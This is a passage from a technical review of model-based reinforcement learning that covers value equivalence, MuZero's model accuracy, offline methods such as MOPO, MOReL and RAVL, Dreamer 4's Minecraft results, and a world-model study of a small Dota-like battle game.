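T_π v(s) = average of [ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

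taken over the actions a that π chooses and the next states s′ that follow. Two models are *value equivalent* for a set of policies Π and a set of functions V if they give the same result for every π in Π and every v in V.

Suppose a command takes the real robot to the left side of the table, but the model puts it on the right side. Both spots are five moves from the dock under the current policy, so with γ = 0.9 each has a value of 0.66. The update for the previous position is therefore 0.9 × 0.66 = 0.59 in both reality and the model, and the error has no effect for this policy and its value function. Under a different policy, the robot always turns left after passing the table, which leads to the dock from the left side but into a wall from the right. The two spots then have different values, so the model gives the wrong update.

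Each additional policy or function can rule out more models. Grimm and colleagues prove that only a perfect model remains when the sets contain all policies and all functions. They also calculate how quickly the set of remaining models shrinks when the rewards are known. On a floor with 100 positions and four possible moves, the next-state probabilities contain 39,600 free numbers. Requiring equivalence for 50 independent functions and four policies, each always making a different move, leaves at most 20,000 free numbers. With 100 independent functions, only the true probabilities are left.

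A model can therefore be simple if it only has to predict the values of a few policies, but a planner needs to compare many. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues cite a result from *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) that a model must give the correct value for every deterministic policy (one that always takes the same action in a given state) to guarantee optimal planning. MuZero, however, trains only on data from policies it has already played.

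### Testing the model on policies it has not seen

Policy-induced shift can enter MuZero's search before the agent's behaviour changes, because the model is trained on action sequences that the agent played, while the search also tries others. These can include illegal moves, since MuZero checks the rules only for the first move of a search. Schrittwieser and colleagues explain that this works because the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its data. The policy prior therefore keeps the search away from moves whose consequences the model was never trained to predict.

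He and colleagues tested how well the model does without this protection. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart), 30 on Lunar Lander, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. All three environments were deterministic, so any action sequence had one correct return to compare with the model's prediction.

For the agent's own policy, the model's predictions were almost exact a few steps ahead, but the error grew with the number of steps, up to the five or ten used in training. He et al. then evaluated every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and of four in the other two games. The model's error tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to play.

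Many unlikely sequences are bad play, and a planner could misjudge them without much harm. The researchers therefore also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, usually better policies. The errors were large in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, so a planner with such a model can't reliably recognise the better policy, even with a deeper search. The effect was weaker in Breakout, possibly because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

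The last experiment measured what the model contributes to planning. In a normal MuZero search, part of the benefit may come from the value network, so He and colleagues replaced its estimates with random rollouts in the model. They ran this search with the policy prior and with a uniform prior that treats all actions alike, and repeated both versions with the true dynamics:

| Environment | Learned model, uniform prior | Learned model, policy prior |
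|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | Works to some extent, far below the true dynamics | Better than the prior alone, but limited |
| Lunar Lander | Fails completely | Better than the prior alone, but limited |
| Breakout | Fails completely | No better than the prior alone |

Measurements in Cart Pole explain part of the difference. With the policy prior, the search stayed closer to the agent's usual actions, and the model's value errors along the simulated paths were smaller. Like a reference-policy penalty, the prior discourages the search from moving far from a policy on which the model is fairly accurate. However, a much better policy may lie outside the region that the search explores, and the model might evaluate that policy inaccurately even if the search reached it.

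MuZero nevertheless reached superhuman play in board games. It doesn't have to find the best policy in a single search, because each small improvement produces new games for the model to learn from. He and colleagues speculate that the model may help mainly by giving the agent a richer way to represent values and policies. They didn't test board games, where longer searches did help, and they caution that their results may not apply to methods with additional losses. Murphy describes one such method, EfficientZero, which adds a loss for the difference between the predicted hidden state and the one computed from the real next observation.

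### Better prediction without better control

Most world models are trained to predict accurately, and a planner or policy then uses them to maximise reward. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) calls the gap between these two goals *objective mismatch*. The exploitability theorem explains why a slightly wrong model can misrank policies. Lambert and colleagues examine experimentally how loosely prediction accuracy and reward are connected in practice.

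"Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning" (Lambert et al., 2020) compared the accuracy of learned models with the reward a cross-entropy planner earned using them. It tested 1,000 models for cartpole and 2,400 for half-cheetah, a simulated running task. Accuracy was measured by log-likelihood, which is higher when a model gives more probability to the next states in held-out recordings. On recordings of expert behaviour, more accurate models tended to earn more reward, though with many exceptions. On data spread over the whole range of states and actions, there was no clear relationship, because accuracy in states far from those visited when solving the task does little to improve control.

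The researchers also looked for an accurate model that produces poor control. They started with a cartpole model that earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. The reward fell to 98, while the log-likelihood rose slightly. A small change in the predictions had led the planner to choose a different action at a critical moment. The result shows that a good accuracy score can't rule out such models, though it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces them.

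As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's trajectory. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good trajectory in advance. Models trained only on points very close to the trajectory did worse, because the planner's actions were partly random and sometimes took the system away from that trajectory.

*Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky et al., 2021) proposes training the model and the policy on one shared objective, a lower bound on the real return. A classifier learns to tell real transitions from imagined ones. The model learns to produce transitions that look real, and the policy learns to avoid states where the model's transitions look unrealistic. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert et al., 2023) surveys this and other approaches, and describes how best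 to learn the model as unresolved.

*Models, Pixels, and Rewards* (Babaeizadeh, Saffar and colleagues, 2020) gives evidence against the more radical solution that value equivalence suggests, which is to stop predicting anything that doesn't affect reward. It compared five model designs on seven control tasks with camera images, using the cross-entropy method for all of them. When all designs learned from the same recordings, the one that predicted only rewards scored 217 on a running task and 300 on a walking task, while the best image-predicting designs scored 503 and 731. On two other tasks, the reward-only design did about as well as the rest. Task performance was also more closely related to accuracy in predicting images than to accuracy in predicting rewards.

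A likely reason is that images provide far more information to learn from than a single reward per step. The comparison isn't a direct test of MuZero, which also learns from values and search results. But DreamerV3 also performed much worse when image reconstruction no longer shaped its latent state.

The importance of the mismatch also depends on whether the environment stays the same. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable on a single fixed task, where the model can specialise in the states the current policy visits. After a sudden change, the agent needs a model that is accurate for its new behaviour, so specialisation becomes a serious problem.

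### Short plans around a learned policy

TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2024) combines a planner with a learned policy and value network. Its model predicts latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing observations. At each decision, the planner evaluates 512 three-action sequences, 24 of them proposed by the policy, and refines them over six rounds, much as the cross-entropy method does. The value network estimates the return after the third action. Each decision takes 9,216 model steps, far fewer than PlaNet needs.

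Spieler and Behnke's Dream-MPC reduces the number to 15. It takes five action sequences from the policy and passes gradients back through the model to calculate how to change each action to raise the predicted return. It adjusts each sequence once, then carries out the first action of the best one. To discourage plans that depend on unreliable values, it subtracts a penalty that grows when several value networks disagree.

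How well Dream-MPC works depends largely on the quality of its policy. With TD-MPC2's policy, it averaged 433 on eight simulated control tasks, compared with 367 for the policy alone and 657 for TD-MPC2's own planner. With BMPC, a variant whose policy learns to imitate the planner, Dream-MPC's mean score over 24 tasks was 20.5% higher than the original BMPC planner's. As with MuZero's prior, staying close to a poor policy is a disadvantage.

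Spieler and Behnke checked for model exploitation by comparing predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, in which a two-part pendulum has to swing upright. They used a version of Dream-MPC built on Dreamer, with a 15-step horizon and no uncertainty penalty. Predicted and actual returns differed only slightly over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They conclude that the policy may not exploit the model, probably because the horizon is short and replanning at every step helps compensate for errors.

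Both reasons are plausible, but the experiment doesn't test them separately. The planner also has far fewer opportunities to find an error with five candidates and one adjustment than PlaNet's planner has with 120,000 model steps. Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that their models may be less accurate on other tasks. The agent's average score was only 147 out of a possible 1,000, so the result is weak evidence about how a highly skilled policy would behave.

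A short horizon also makes the plan depend more on the value network, which can be wrong too. On Dog Run, a difficult task with 38 controls, TD-MPC2's value estimates were too high early in training and too low at the end. This is partly because the planner chooses the real actions, while the value network has to estimate the return of the policy alone. Spieler and Behnke also took value networks from a TD-MPC2 agent trained without its planner and used them to evaluate episodes played by BMPC's much stronger policy. The networks gave nearly the same low value to every episode, probably because their training data contained no behaviour that good. Networks from an agent trained with the planner made smaller errors, which suggests that the planner's wider search had produced more varied data.

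When the agent can't collect new data, a wide search loses this advantage because nothing corrects the errors it finds. Spieler and Behnke suggest that a planner that stays close to its policy may suit that case better.

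## Training from a fixed dataset: from MOPO to Dreamer 4

In a Dyna loop, a robot whose model wrongly lets it drive through a table eventually hits the real table, and the recording of that collision corrects the model. *Offline reinforcement learning* removes this correction, because the agent gets a fixed dataset of recordings and no new real experience until training is over. If all the recordings come from the policy that kept to the walls, the model's predictions for the middle of the room stay wrong however long training lasts. Engineers accept this limitation where practice is dangerous or expensive, as in driving and medicine.

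Most methods for this setting are pessimistic. They lower the predicted return wherever the model may be wrong, so the policy gains little by going there.

### MOPO: a penalty for uncertainty

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, first ran MBPO on fixed datasets without changing it. Although its designers had assumed a steady supply of new data, it did far better than SAC, which has no model. On recordings from the training of a simulated running robot, the half-cheetah, MBPO scored 47.3 and SAC −2.4, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. Yu and colleagues then kept most of MBPO and changed the reward:

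r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here u(s, a) estimates how wrong the model may be about the result of action a in state s, and λ controls the size of the penalty for that uncertainty.

In the earlier example, the route through the table takes ten moves and the detour sixteen, with γ = 0.9. Suppose u is 0.3 for the fifth and sixth moves of the direct route, which pass through the table, and 0.005 for every other move. Staying put has a u of zero. The penalised returns are then:

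| λ | Through the table | Detour | Staying put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.01 | 0.17 | 0 |
| 6 | −2.01 | −0.04 | 0 |

With λ at 0.3, the trained policy still takes the route through the table. With λ at 6, the penalty is so large, even on the well-recorded floor, that the robot never leaves its starting place. Any value between about 0.5 and 5 produces the detour.

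The penalty comes from an exact formula for the gap between a policy's return in the model, Ĵ, and its real return, J:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ Σ γᵗ E[G(sₜ, aₜ)]

E averages over the policy's imagined rollouts. G is the value, in the real environment, of the model's predicted next state minus that of the true next state. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, one wrong prediction changes the value by at most the total variation distance times 1/(1−γ). So if u is never smaller than that distance and λ = γ/(1−γ), the penalised return J̃ never exceeds the real return. The simulation lemma assumes the model's worst error at every step, whereas this bound counts only errors in the states and actions the policy visits in its imagined rollouts.

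Let π̂ be the policy with the highest penalised return, and let ε_u(π) be the discounted sum of u along the imagined rollouts of any other policy π. Then

J(π̂) ≥ J̃(π̂) ≥ J̃(π) ≥ J(π) − 2λε_u(π).

The model learned from the recordings, so the policy that made them has a small ε_u, and π̂ should perform at least about as well as that policy. π̂ can also do better, by as much as the reliable parts of the model allow.

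The guarantee depends on u, which nobody can compute without knowing the real dynamics. Yu and colleagues use an ensemble like MBPO's and set u to the largest spread that any of its networks predicts. They acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. If all the networks share an error, such as letting the robot pass through the table, the penalty there may be close to zero. They also tune λ by hand. In the example above, the proof's value of λ would be 9, which would keep the robot parked.

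On D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, MOPO had the best score for all three robots on the "mixed" datasets, which contain everything a partly trained agent collected while learning. It did badly on some narrower datasets. On "medium" recordings of the two-legged walker, which come from a single half-trained policy, it scored 17.8, while BRAC-v, a model-free method that penalises departures from the recorded behaviour, scored 81.3. On a hopper dataset half of which came from a fully trained policy, MOPO scored 23.7, while copying the recorded actions scored 111.9. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) also notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

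Two further tasks required behaviour that the recordings did not contain. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a half-cheetah learning to run and replaced the rewards with ones for jumping. They also took recordings of an ant learning to run and changed the rewards so that it had to run at an angle of 30 degrees. On the jumping task, MOPO's return was 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for plain MBPO. On the ant task, MOPO reached 2,531, slightly above the best recorded episode at 2,312, while MBPO reached 14. MOPO could therefore learn new behaviour despite its penalty, and on the ant task it needed the penalty to succeed.

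### MOReL: ending the rollout

MOPO lets the policy pass through a small region where the model is uncertain if the reward beyond it is large enough. *MOReL* (Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2020) uses a stricter rule. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions for a state and action. If that distance exceeds a threshold, the state-action pair counts as unknown, and the imagined rollout moves to an extra state named HALT, where it stays permanently and receives a reward of −κ at every step.

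With κ = 1 and γ = 0.9, the direct route through the table has a value of −5.9 if its fifth move counts as unknown. The detour's value stays at 0.21 because familiar steps carry no penalty.

Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's value in this altered model can exceed its real value by at most 2γR_max α/(1−γ)², plus a term for any error in the starting states. Here R_max is the largest absolute reward, and α is the largest model error among the known pairs. The model's errors about the table therefore don't count toward α, provided that the threshold correctly marks the table as unknown.

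The agent's loss from this caution depends on how soon the policy that is best in the real environment would enter unknown territory. If that happens after T steps, the loss is at most about γᵀ times the range of possible values. With γ = 0.99, that is 61% of the range for T = 50 but less than 1% for T = 500. A matching lower bound shows that in the worst case no offline algorithm can do much better, because the recordings may leave out what a good policy needs.

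MOReL had the best average result on 12 of 20 combinations of robot and dataset. Without HALT, training in the same kind of model at first worked about as well as earlier model-free methods, but on three of the four robots the real return could fall quickly after a few hundred policy updates. Kidambi and colleagues attribute the fall to the policy exploiting the model. With HALT, learning was steadier, and the return in the altered model never rose much above the real one. Results still depended heavily on the dataset. On the ant, MOReL reached 3,663 with data from a half-trained policy and 1,001 with the same amount of random data.

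Later methods have kept the idea. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, cuts off rollouts in regions where the model is unreliable, and shows that this is equivalent to entering a HALT state with a reward of zero.

*COMBO* (2021) drops the estimate of model uncertainty, which it says may be unreliable for deep networks. Instead, it lowers the value network's estimates for state-action pairs outside the data. According to *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), COMBO builds on MOPO's code, and an engineer can combine COMBO's value update, MOPO's penalty and MOReL's halting rule in one algorithm.

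All these methods have settings that control how cautious they are, and the COMBO paper lists how to choose them from the dataset alone as an open problem. Ha and Schmidhuber chose their temperature by testing policies in the real environment, but someone who can't do that has no such check on λ or MOReL's threshold.

### Perfect dynamics and failed policies

If model error is the main obstacle, a perfect model should make pessimism unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics while keeping the rest of the training procedure. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties in MOPO, MOReL and a stronger successor, MOBILE, all become zero. The methods then reduce to the same procedure, MBPO on a fixed dataset, and one set of results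 stands for all of them:

| Robot and dataset | MOBILE with learned model | Same procedure with true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, mixed | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| Hopper, medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| Hopper, mixed | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| Walker, medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| Walker, mixed | 89.9 | 7.9 |
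| Walker, medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |

The half-cheetah mostly escaped, but the walker lost over 90% of its score on every dataset. The cause is the short rollout. Methods of this family update the estimated value Q of an action as follows:

Q(s, a) ← r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

The update changes the value at s using the value at s′. Suppose each rollout starts from a recorded state near the wall and lasts two moves. A spot on the rug that is two moves from the nearest recorded state can be reached only on the last move, so it appears in the training data as s′ but never as s. Its value is whatever the network happens to output, perhaps 5, although no state in this room is worth more than 1. Updates then move the value of the state one move earlier to 4.5, and the value of the one before that to 4.05. The policy heads for the rug, and further imagined rollouts don't correct the 5.

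Sims and colleagues call such places *edge-of-reach states*. Value estimates there can be too high or too low, but the policy learns to exploit the ones that are too high, as it does with model errors. Since one network estimates all the values, raising the values of neighbouring states may also raise the value at the edge, which then raises the neighbours' values again. In one experiment with a learned model and no penalty, the estimates grew beyond 10¹⁰.

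Collecting new real data would break this cycle, because the robot would drive onto the rug and later rollouts could start from there. But in the offline setting, the pool of starting states never grows. Edge-of-reach states can really occur, unlike the impossible states that *Hallucinating Value* warned about, and the model may predict them correctly.

Two further results support this explanation. In a small two-dimensional world with known dynamics, rollouts of 10 steps instead of the full 30 led to the same collapse, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach state regardless of reward. When the researchers supplied correct values for the edge-of-reach states alone, which were 0.4% of the states in training, the policy learned the task. The second result comes from the learned models of the benchmark robots, where imagined rewards stayed below 10 per step and were no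 higher than the real ones. Model exploitation could explain values of 10¹⁰ only if imagined rewards were around 10⁸ per step.

Their own method, RAVL, trains at least ten value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for s′. The estimates differ most at states where the networks are never trained, so taking the lowest reduces the value of edge-of-reach states even when the model is perfect. With the true dynamics, RAVL scored between 76 and 109 on all nine datasets. With learned models, it roughly matched the best earlier methods without penalizing model uncertainty.

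These results make good D4RL scores weaker evidence that pessimism protects a policy from model errors. Model uncertainty tends to grow with distance from the recordings, and edge-of-reach states also lie far from them, so a penalty on uncertainty happens to penalize some of those states too. The overlap is only moderate. Across three datasets, the correlation between MOPO's penalty and the disagreement among RAVL's value networks ranged from 0.27 to 0.49. Sims and colleagues also point out that models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate. When a model does make errors such as letting robots pass through tables, model errors and edge-of-reach states can occur together, and RAVL alone addresses only the edge-of-reach states.

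### Long rollouts without pessimism

If short rollouts cause false values, longer ones may remove them. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, pursue this idea with a method named NEUBAY. For a rollout of H steps, the training target for the first state is

r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᴴ⁻¹r_H + γᴴQ(last state).

The doubtful value estimate at the end of an H-step rollout has weight γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that weight is 0.95 for 5 steps, 0.53 for 64 and 0.006 for 512. Longer rollouts therefore rely less on the value network and more on the model's predicted rewards, which are safer as long as the model stays accurate.

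NEUBAY also drops the penalty on uncertainty. It treats each network in the ensemble as one possible version of the world, and trains a policy with memory to do well on average across them. Once it starts to act, the policy can work out which version it is in. Ni and colleagues illustrate this with two slot machines. The first pays out half the time, and all the data come from it, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent always plays it. Their agent tries the second machine for a while and then settles on whichever seems better. It loses a little if the second machine is worse, but gains much more if it is better.

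NEUBAY limits compounding error by starting rollouts from states anywhere in the recordings and ending them when the networks disagree too much. Unlike MOReL, it does not penalize the policy when a rollout ends this way. Rollouts typically last between 64 and 512 steps. The 200-step rollouts that did badly in the MBPO experiments had a fixed length, so they could continue long after the model had become unreliable.

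Across 33 datasets, NEUBAY was about level with the leading pessimistic methods and set new best results on seven. Versions with short rollouts failed because their value estimates became far too high, which fits the diagnosis by Sims and colleagues. NEUBAY did best on poor data and on medium-quality data with moderate coverage, where copying the recorded behavior gains little. These results show that pessimism is one option among several, but they don't show that it is a mistake. An agent that tries an unfamiliar action is testing it in the real world, and people often choose offline training to avoid such tests, which might cause harm when they involve a drug or a car.

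### Dreamer 4: three phases on one dataset

Dreamer 4 applies offline training to Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues trained it only on 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors. The agent sees only the screen and acts through mouse and keyboard at 20 steps per second. A human player needs about 24,000 such actions to reach a diamond. The earlier DreamerV3 found diamonds by playing the game, with direct access to its inventory and simplified crafting commands.

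Training has three phases:

1. *World model pretraining.* A tokenizer learns to compress each frame into a set of numbers. A second network, the dynamics model, then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier frames and actions.
2. *Agent finetuning.* The dynamics model gets additional outputs that predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks, such as "mine iron ore" or "craft a stone pickaxe". Training a policy to copy recorded actions in this way is known as *behaviour cloning*.
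3. *Imagination training.* The policy practises on rollouts that the model generates from recorded starting points. Only the policy and a value network change in this phase, and the model stays fixed.

The tokenizer and dynamics model together have 2 billion parameters. Both are transformers, the architecture used in most language models, and they replace the recurrent model of the earlier Dreamers.

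Two design choices in the second phase keep the model from becoming too optimistic. First, the dynamics model continues to train on an even sample of all recordings, while the policy learns to copy sequences in which players completed one of the tasks. A model trained mainly on successes could come to predict success whatever the agent does. Second, information about the current task is kept out of the frame predictions, because the model might otherwise learn that diamonds tend to appear when the task is to find them.

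### Keeping long imagined videos stable

Dreamer 4 generates frames by *diffusion*, which turns random noise into an image in several steps. During training, the computer mixes a compressed frame z₁ with noise z₀:

z_τ = (1−τ)z₀ + τz₁

The signal level τ runs from 0, pure noise, to 1, a clean frame, and the network learns to remove the noise. Ordinary diffusion models often need 64 or more steps per frame, which is too slow for imagination training. Dreamer 4's training objective, *shortcut forcing*, combines shortcut models with diffusion forcing. In a shortcut model, the network also receives the step size as an input. It learns the smallest steps from real frames, and for a larger step it learns to match the result of two steps half as large. Four steps per frame are then enough. Diffusion forcing gives each frame of a training video its own noise level, so the network learns to continue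 a video from imperfect earlier frames.

Many such models predict the difference z₁ − z₀, which points from the noise to the frame. This target contains the noise, so the network has to produce fine, irregular detail. Small errors in that detail can build up when each generated frame becomes part of the input for the next. Dreamer 4 predicts the clean frame z₁ instead. For the smallest steps, its loss is the squared distance ‖ẑ₁ − z₁‖², weighted by 0.9τ + 0.1 so that training concentrates on frames with less noise. When generating video, it also adds a little noise to the earlier frames before predicting the next one, which makes the model less sensitive to small flaws in its own output.

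Hafner and colleagues tested these choices by comparing the statistics of generated 20-second videos with those of real video, where a lower score is better. The basic diffusion model scored 306 with 64 steps per frame and 875 with four. Turning it into a shortcut model lowered the four-step score to 329. Predicting clean frames lowered it only to 326, but also measuring errors in the clean frame in the loss lowered it to 151, and adding the weighting lowered it to 102. The finished model scored 57, compared with 124 for the same architecture with the older kind of target, and ran at 21 frames per second on one processor.

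The score is weak evidence of whether actions have the right effects, since a video can look natural while the wrong block breaks. A second test is more relevant to training a policy. A person used a mouse and keyboard to attempt 16 tasks inside each model, such as building a wall and riding a boat. The player completed 14 in Dreamer 4's model and 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After the player had placed a few blocks, Oasis tended to add large structures that nobody had built. Dreamer 4's model still sometimes blurs or changes items in the inventory, and it uses only the last 9.6 seconds of video.

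The model can learn most of what it knows from video without recorded actions. Trained on all 2,541 hours of video but with actions for only 100 hours, it achieved 85% of the gain from full action data on one measure of prediction accuracy and 100% on another. For other applications, this could matter as much as the diamond result, since video without recorded actions is far easier to find.

### Staying near the recorded players

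The third phase needs some protection against model exploitation. Dreamer 4 has no penalty for model uncertainty, and uses a reference-policy penalty instead. The reference is a frozen copy of the policy from the second phase, π_prior, which imitates the contractors. The policy minimises

L = ½ avg₋[ln π(a|s)] − ½ avg₊[ln π(a|s)] + 0.3 avg[KL(π(·|s) ‖ π_prior(·|s))].

The average avg₊ covers imagined steps whose λ-return was at least as high as the value network's estimate, and avg₋ covers the rest. Minimising L makes the actions in the first group more likely and those in the second less likely. L uses only the sign of the difference between the return and the estimate, so a task with large returns can't dominate the others.

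Suppose the recorded players attack in some situation 30% of the time. If the policy raises this to 50%, the KL divergence is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.03. If the players attack only 1% of the time, raising this to 50% gives a penalty of 0.48. The policy can therefore shift its preferences among things players often do with little penalty, but it needs a consistent benefit to adopt something they rarely do.

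Dreamer 4 penalises unusual behaviour even where the model is accurate, rather than penalising uncertainty about the model as MOPO does. Dreamer 4's penalty is simpler because it needs no estimate of uncertainty, but it gives the agent less of the freedom to leave the data that Yu and colleagues argued for. It also compares actions one state at a time, so over thousands of steps, many small departures from the players' behaviour could still lead to states the players never reached.

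Imagined rollouts in Dreamer 4 also end with an estimate from the value network, so edge-of-reach states could cause problems here. The penalty probably makes this less likely, because a policy that behaves much like the players will mostly end its rollouts in situations found in the recordings.

### From logs to diamonds

Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 real episodes of 60 minutes, in random worlds and with an empty inventory. VPT is OpenAI's earlier agent, which learned by behaviour cloning from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos. The "Gemma 3" agent is a vision-language-action policy built on Google's model of that name. "World model + cloning" is Dreamer 4 before imagination training. The figures are the percentages of episodes in which the agent obtained each item:

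| Item | Dreamer 4 | World model + cloning | Gemma 3 | Cloning | World model + cloning, no task input | Cloning, no task input | VPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 99.1 | 99.6 | 98.5 | 97.3 | 92.6 | 71.4 | 84.3 |
| Planks | 98.9 | 99.6 | 98.3 | 95.7 | 91.6 | 68.6 | 65.3 |
| Crafting table | 98.5 | 99.1 | 97.2 | 93.5 | 90.6 | 63.8 | 4.7 |
| Stick | 98.7 | 98.9 | 97.7 | 95.0 | 90.1 | 62.4 | 52.6 |
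| Wooden pickaxe | 96.6 | 97.3 | 94.1 | 86.5 | 77.3 | 33.8 | 0.0 |
| Cobblestone | 95.9 | 97.2 | 91.6 | 83.9 | 77.4 | 32.0 | 6.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 90.1 | 89.4 | 76.7 | 53.8 | 38.4 | 8.8 | 0.0 |
| Iron ore | 66.7 | 62.9 | 46.3 | 26.5 | 22.0 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Furnace | 58.1 | 51.1 | 42.4 | 16.2 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Iron ingot | 39.5 | 27.8 | 22.5 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Iron pickaxe | 29.0 | 16.9 | 11.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
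| Diamond | 0.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Imagination training made no difference for easy items, which the cloned policy already obtained almost every time. The benefit grew with an item's difficulty. Imagination training raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0% and cut the average time to get one from 17 minutes to 13. Only the policy trained in imagination found diamonds, in seven of its 1,000 episodes.

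Much of the improvement came before the policy practised in the world model. Plain cloning produced an iron pickaxe in 0.6% of episodes, while cloning on top of the pretrained world model produced one in 16.9%. The difference isn't due to the architecture alone, because the world model had also trained on the full dataset, whereas plain cloning used only the sequences that completed a task. Learning to predict video evidently gives a policy useful knowledge even if it never practises in the model.

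The agent also didn't have to work out the order of the tasks, because during the tests it followed a fixed list, from mining logs to using the iron pickaxe and finally mining diamonds. Without task input, the version that combined the world model with cloning made an iron pickaxe in only 0.1% of episodes. DreamerV3 reached its 0.4% without such a list or any human recordings, so comparing the two diamond figures isn't a fair comparison of the methods.

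Practice in this model improved play in the real game, at least while the policy stayed close to the recorded players. How much the penalty contributed is unclear, because none of the comparison agents trained in imagination without it. Hafner and colleagues also don't report success rates inside the model to compare with those in the game, so the size of any remaining exploitation is unknown. For future work they suggest, among other things, adding a small amount of corrective data from the real environment, which would restore part of the Dyna loop.

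## A ten-hero battle game: long imagined games tested in real ones

Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, trained policies for a battle game with ten heroes, with and without a reference-policy penalty, and compared their results in the model and in the real game. Without the penalty, the policy's results in the real game collapsed within a few updates, and none of Kieto's measurements inside the model tracked the fall.

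### The game, the model and the test

The game is a small version of Dota, in which two teams of five heroes try to break through each other's defences. It comes with PufferLib, an open-source library for reinforcement learning. *PufferLib 2.0* (Suarez, 2025) describes five kinds of hero with three abilities each, as well as towers, neutral monsters and "creeps", the computer-controlled soldiers that move along the map's lanes. The teams are called "radiant" and "dire", as in Dota. A game lasts up to 6,000 steps, or ticks, and every hero acts on every tick. The opponent is a trained policy that comes with the game.

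Kieto's world model predicts numbers for 206 units, such as their positions and health, instead of images. Hand-written rules determine when new units appear and how a hero's statistics depend on its level, and a neural network learns the rest from recorded games.

The policy learns only inside this model, by PPO, in imagined episodes of 1,400 ticks. MBPO and Dreamer use much shorter rollouts, of at most 25 steps and about 15 steps, because errors compound. The final policy's real games lasted 5,634 ticks on average, so an imagined episode covers only about a quarter of a typical game.

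Real games supply training data for the model and help choose which version of the policy to keep, but they never update the policy directly. For the final scores, Kieto reserved two sets of seeds (numbers that fix a game's random events) and used neither for any decision during the project.

### From no wins to 70%

Each row of this table adds a change to the row above. The scores are the percentages of real games that the policy won as radiant on reserved seeds:

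| Training | Real games won as radiant |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| PPO in the model, the game's own reward, short episodes | 0.0% |
| Long episodes and a reward for winning | 1.3% |
| PPO on a fleet of machines | 5.7% |
| Half the reward for experience, and extra rewards for intermediate progress | 33.7% |
| Continuous Dyna loop | 53.0% |
| No penalty for deaths, and a reference-policy penalty | 70.2% |

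The first wins came with long episodes and a reward for winning. The largest gain, 28 points, came when Kieto halved the reward for experience, which raises a hero's level. The model overestimated how much experience heroes gained, so a policy could score well by collecting it without getting closer to a win. Halving the reward didn't correct this error, but it reduced how much a policy could gain from exploiting it. The rows are separate experiments with different seeds and lengths, so the differences between them are only rough estimates of what each change contributed.

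The final policy won 421 of 600 games, with a 95% confidence interval of 66.4% to 73.7%. It was the best of 13 policies that Kieto tried on the first reserved set, where it won 71.0%, so part of that score could be due to luck. It won 69.3% on the second set, which suggests that luck added little.

The policy won no games as dire. The shipped policy doesn't win as dire either when it plays against itself, so this match-up strongly favours the radiant side. That advantage isn't enough to win alone, since an untrained policy loses every game even as radiant. But the shipped policy won all 20 games that Kieto recorded with it as radiant. A score of 70.2% is still well below the shipped policy's level, and Kieto doesn't claim to have trained the better player.

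### A collapse that the model's own numbers did not show

In the early runs of the loop, the policy improved at first and then lost its ability to win real games. This happened in every run without a reference-policy penalty. The games Kieto's system collected during these runs had win rates between 0% and 27%, although a policy selected from the first run won 53% of games on the reserved seeds. Evidently, testing in real games had made it possible to find a good version in a mostly poor run.

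Kieto checked whether measurements taken inside the model could have revealed the problem. A measurement's correlation with the real win rate can range from 0, which makes it useless, to 1 or −1, which makes it a perfect guide. No measurement from inside the model exceeded 0.37 in either direction, so none could account for more than about 14% of the variation in real wins. Two simple counts from real games were much better guides, with correlations of 0.84 for kills and 0.82 for the policy's own deaths.

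More deaths went with more wins because the collapsing policies had learned to stay out of fights, and a policy that avoids fighting has few deaths and few kills.

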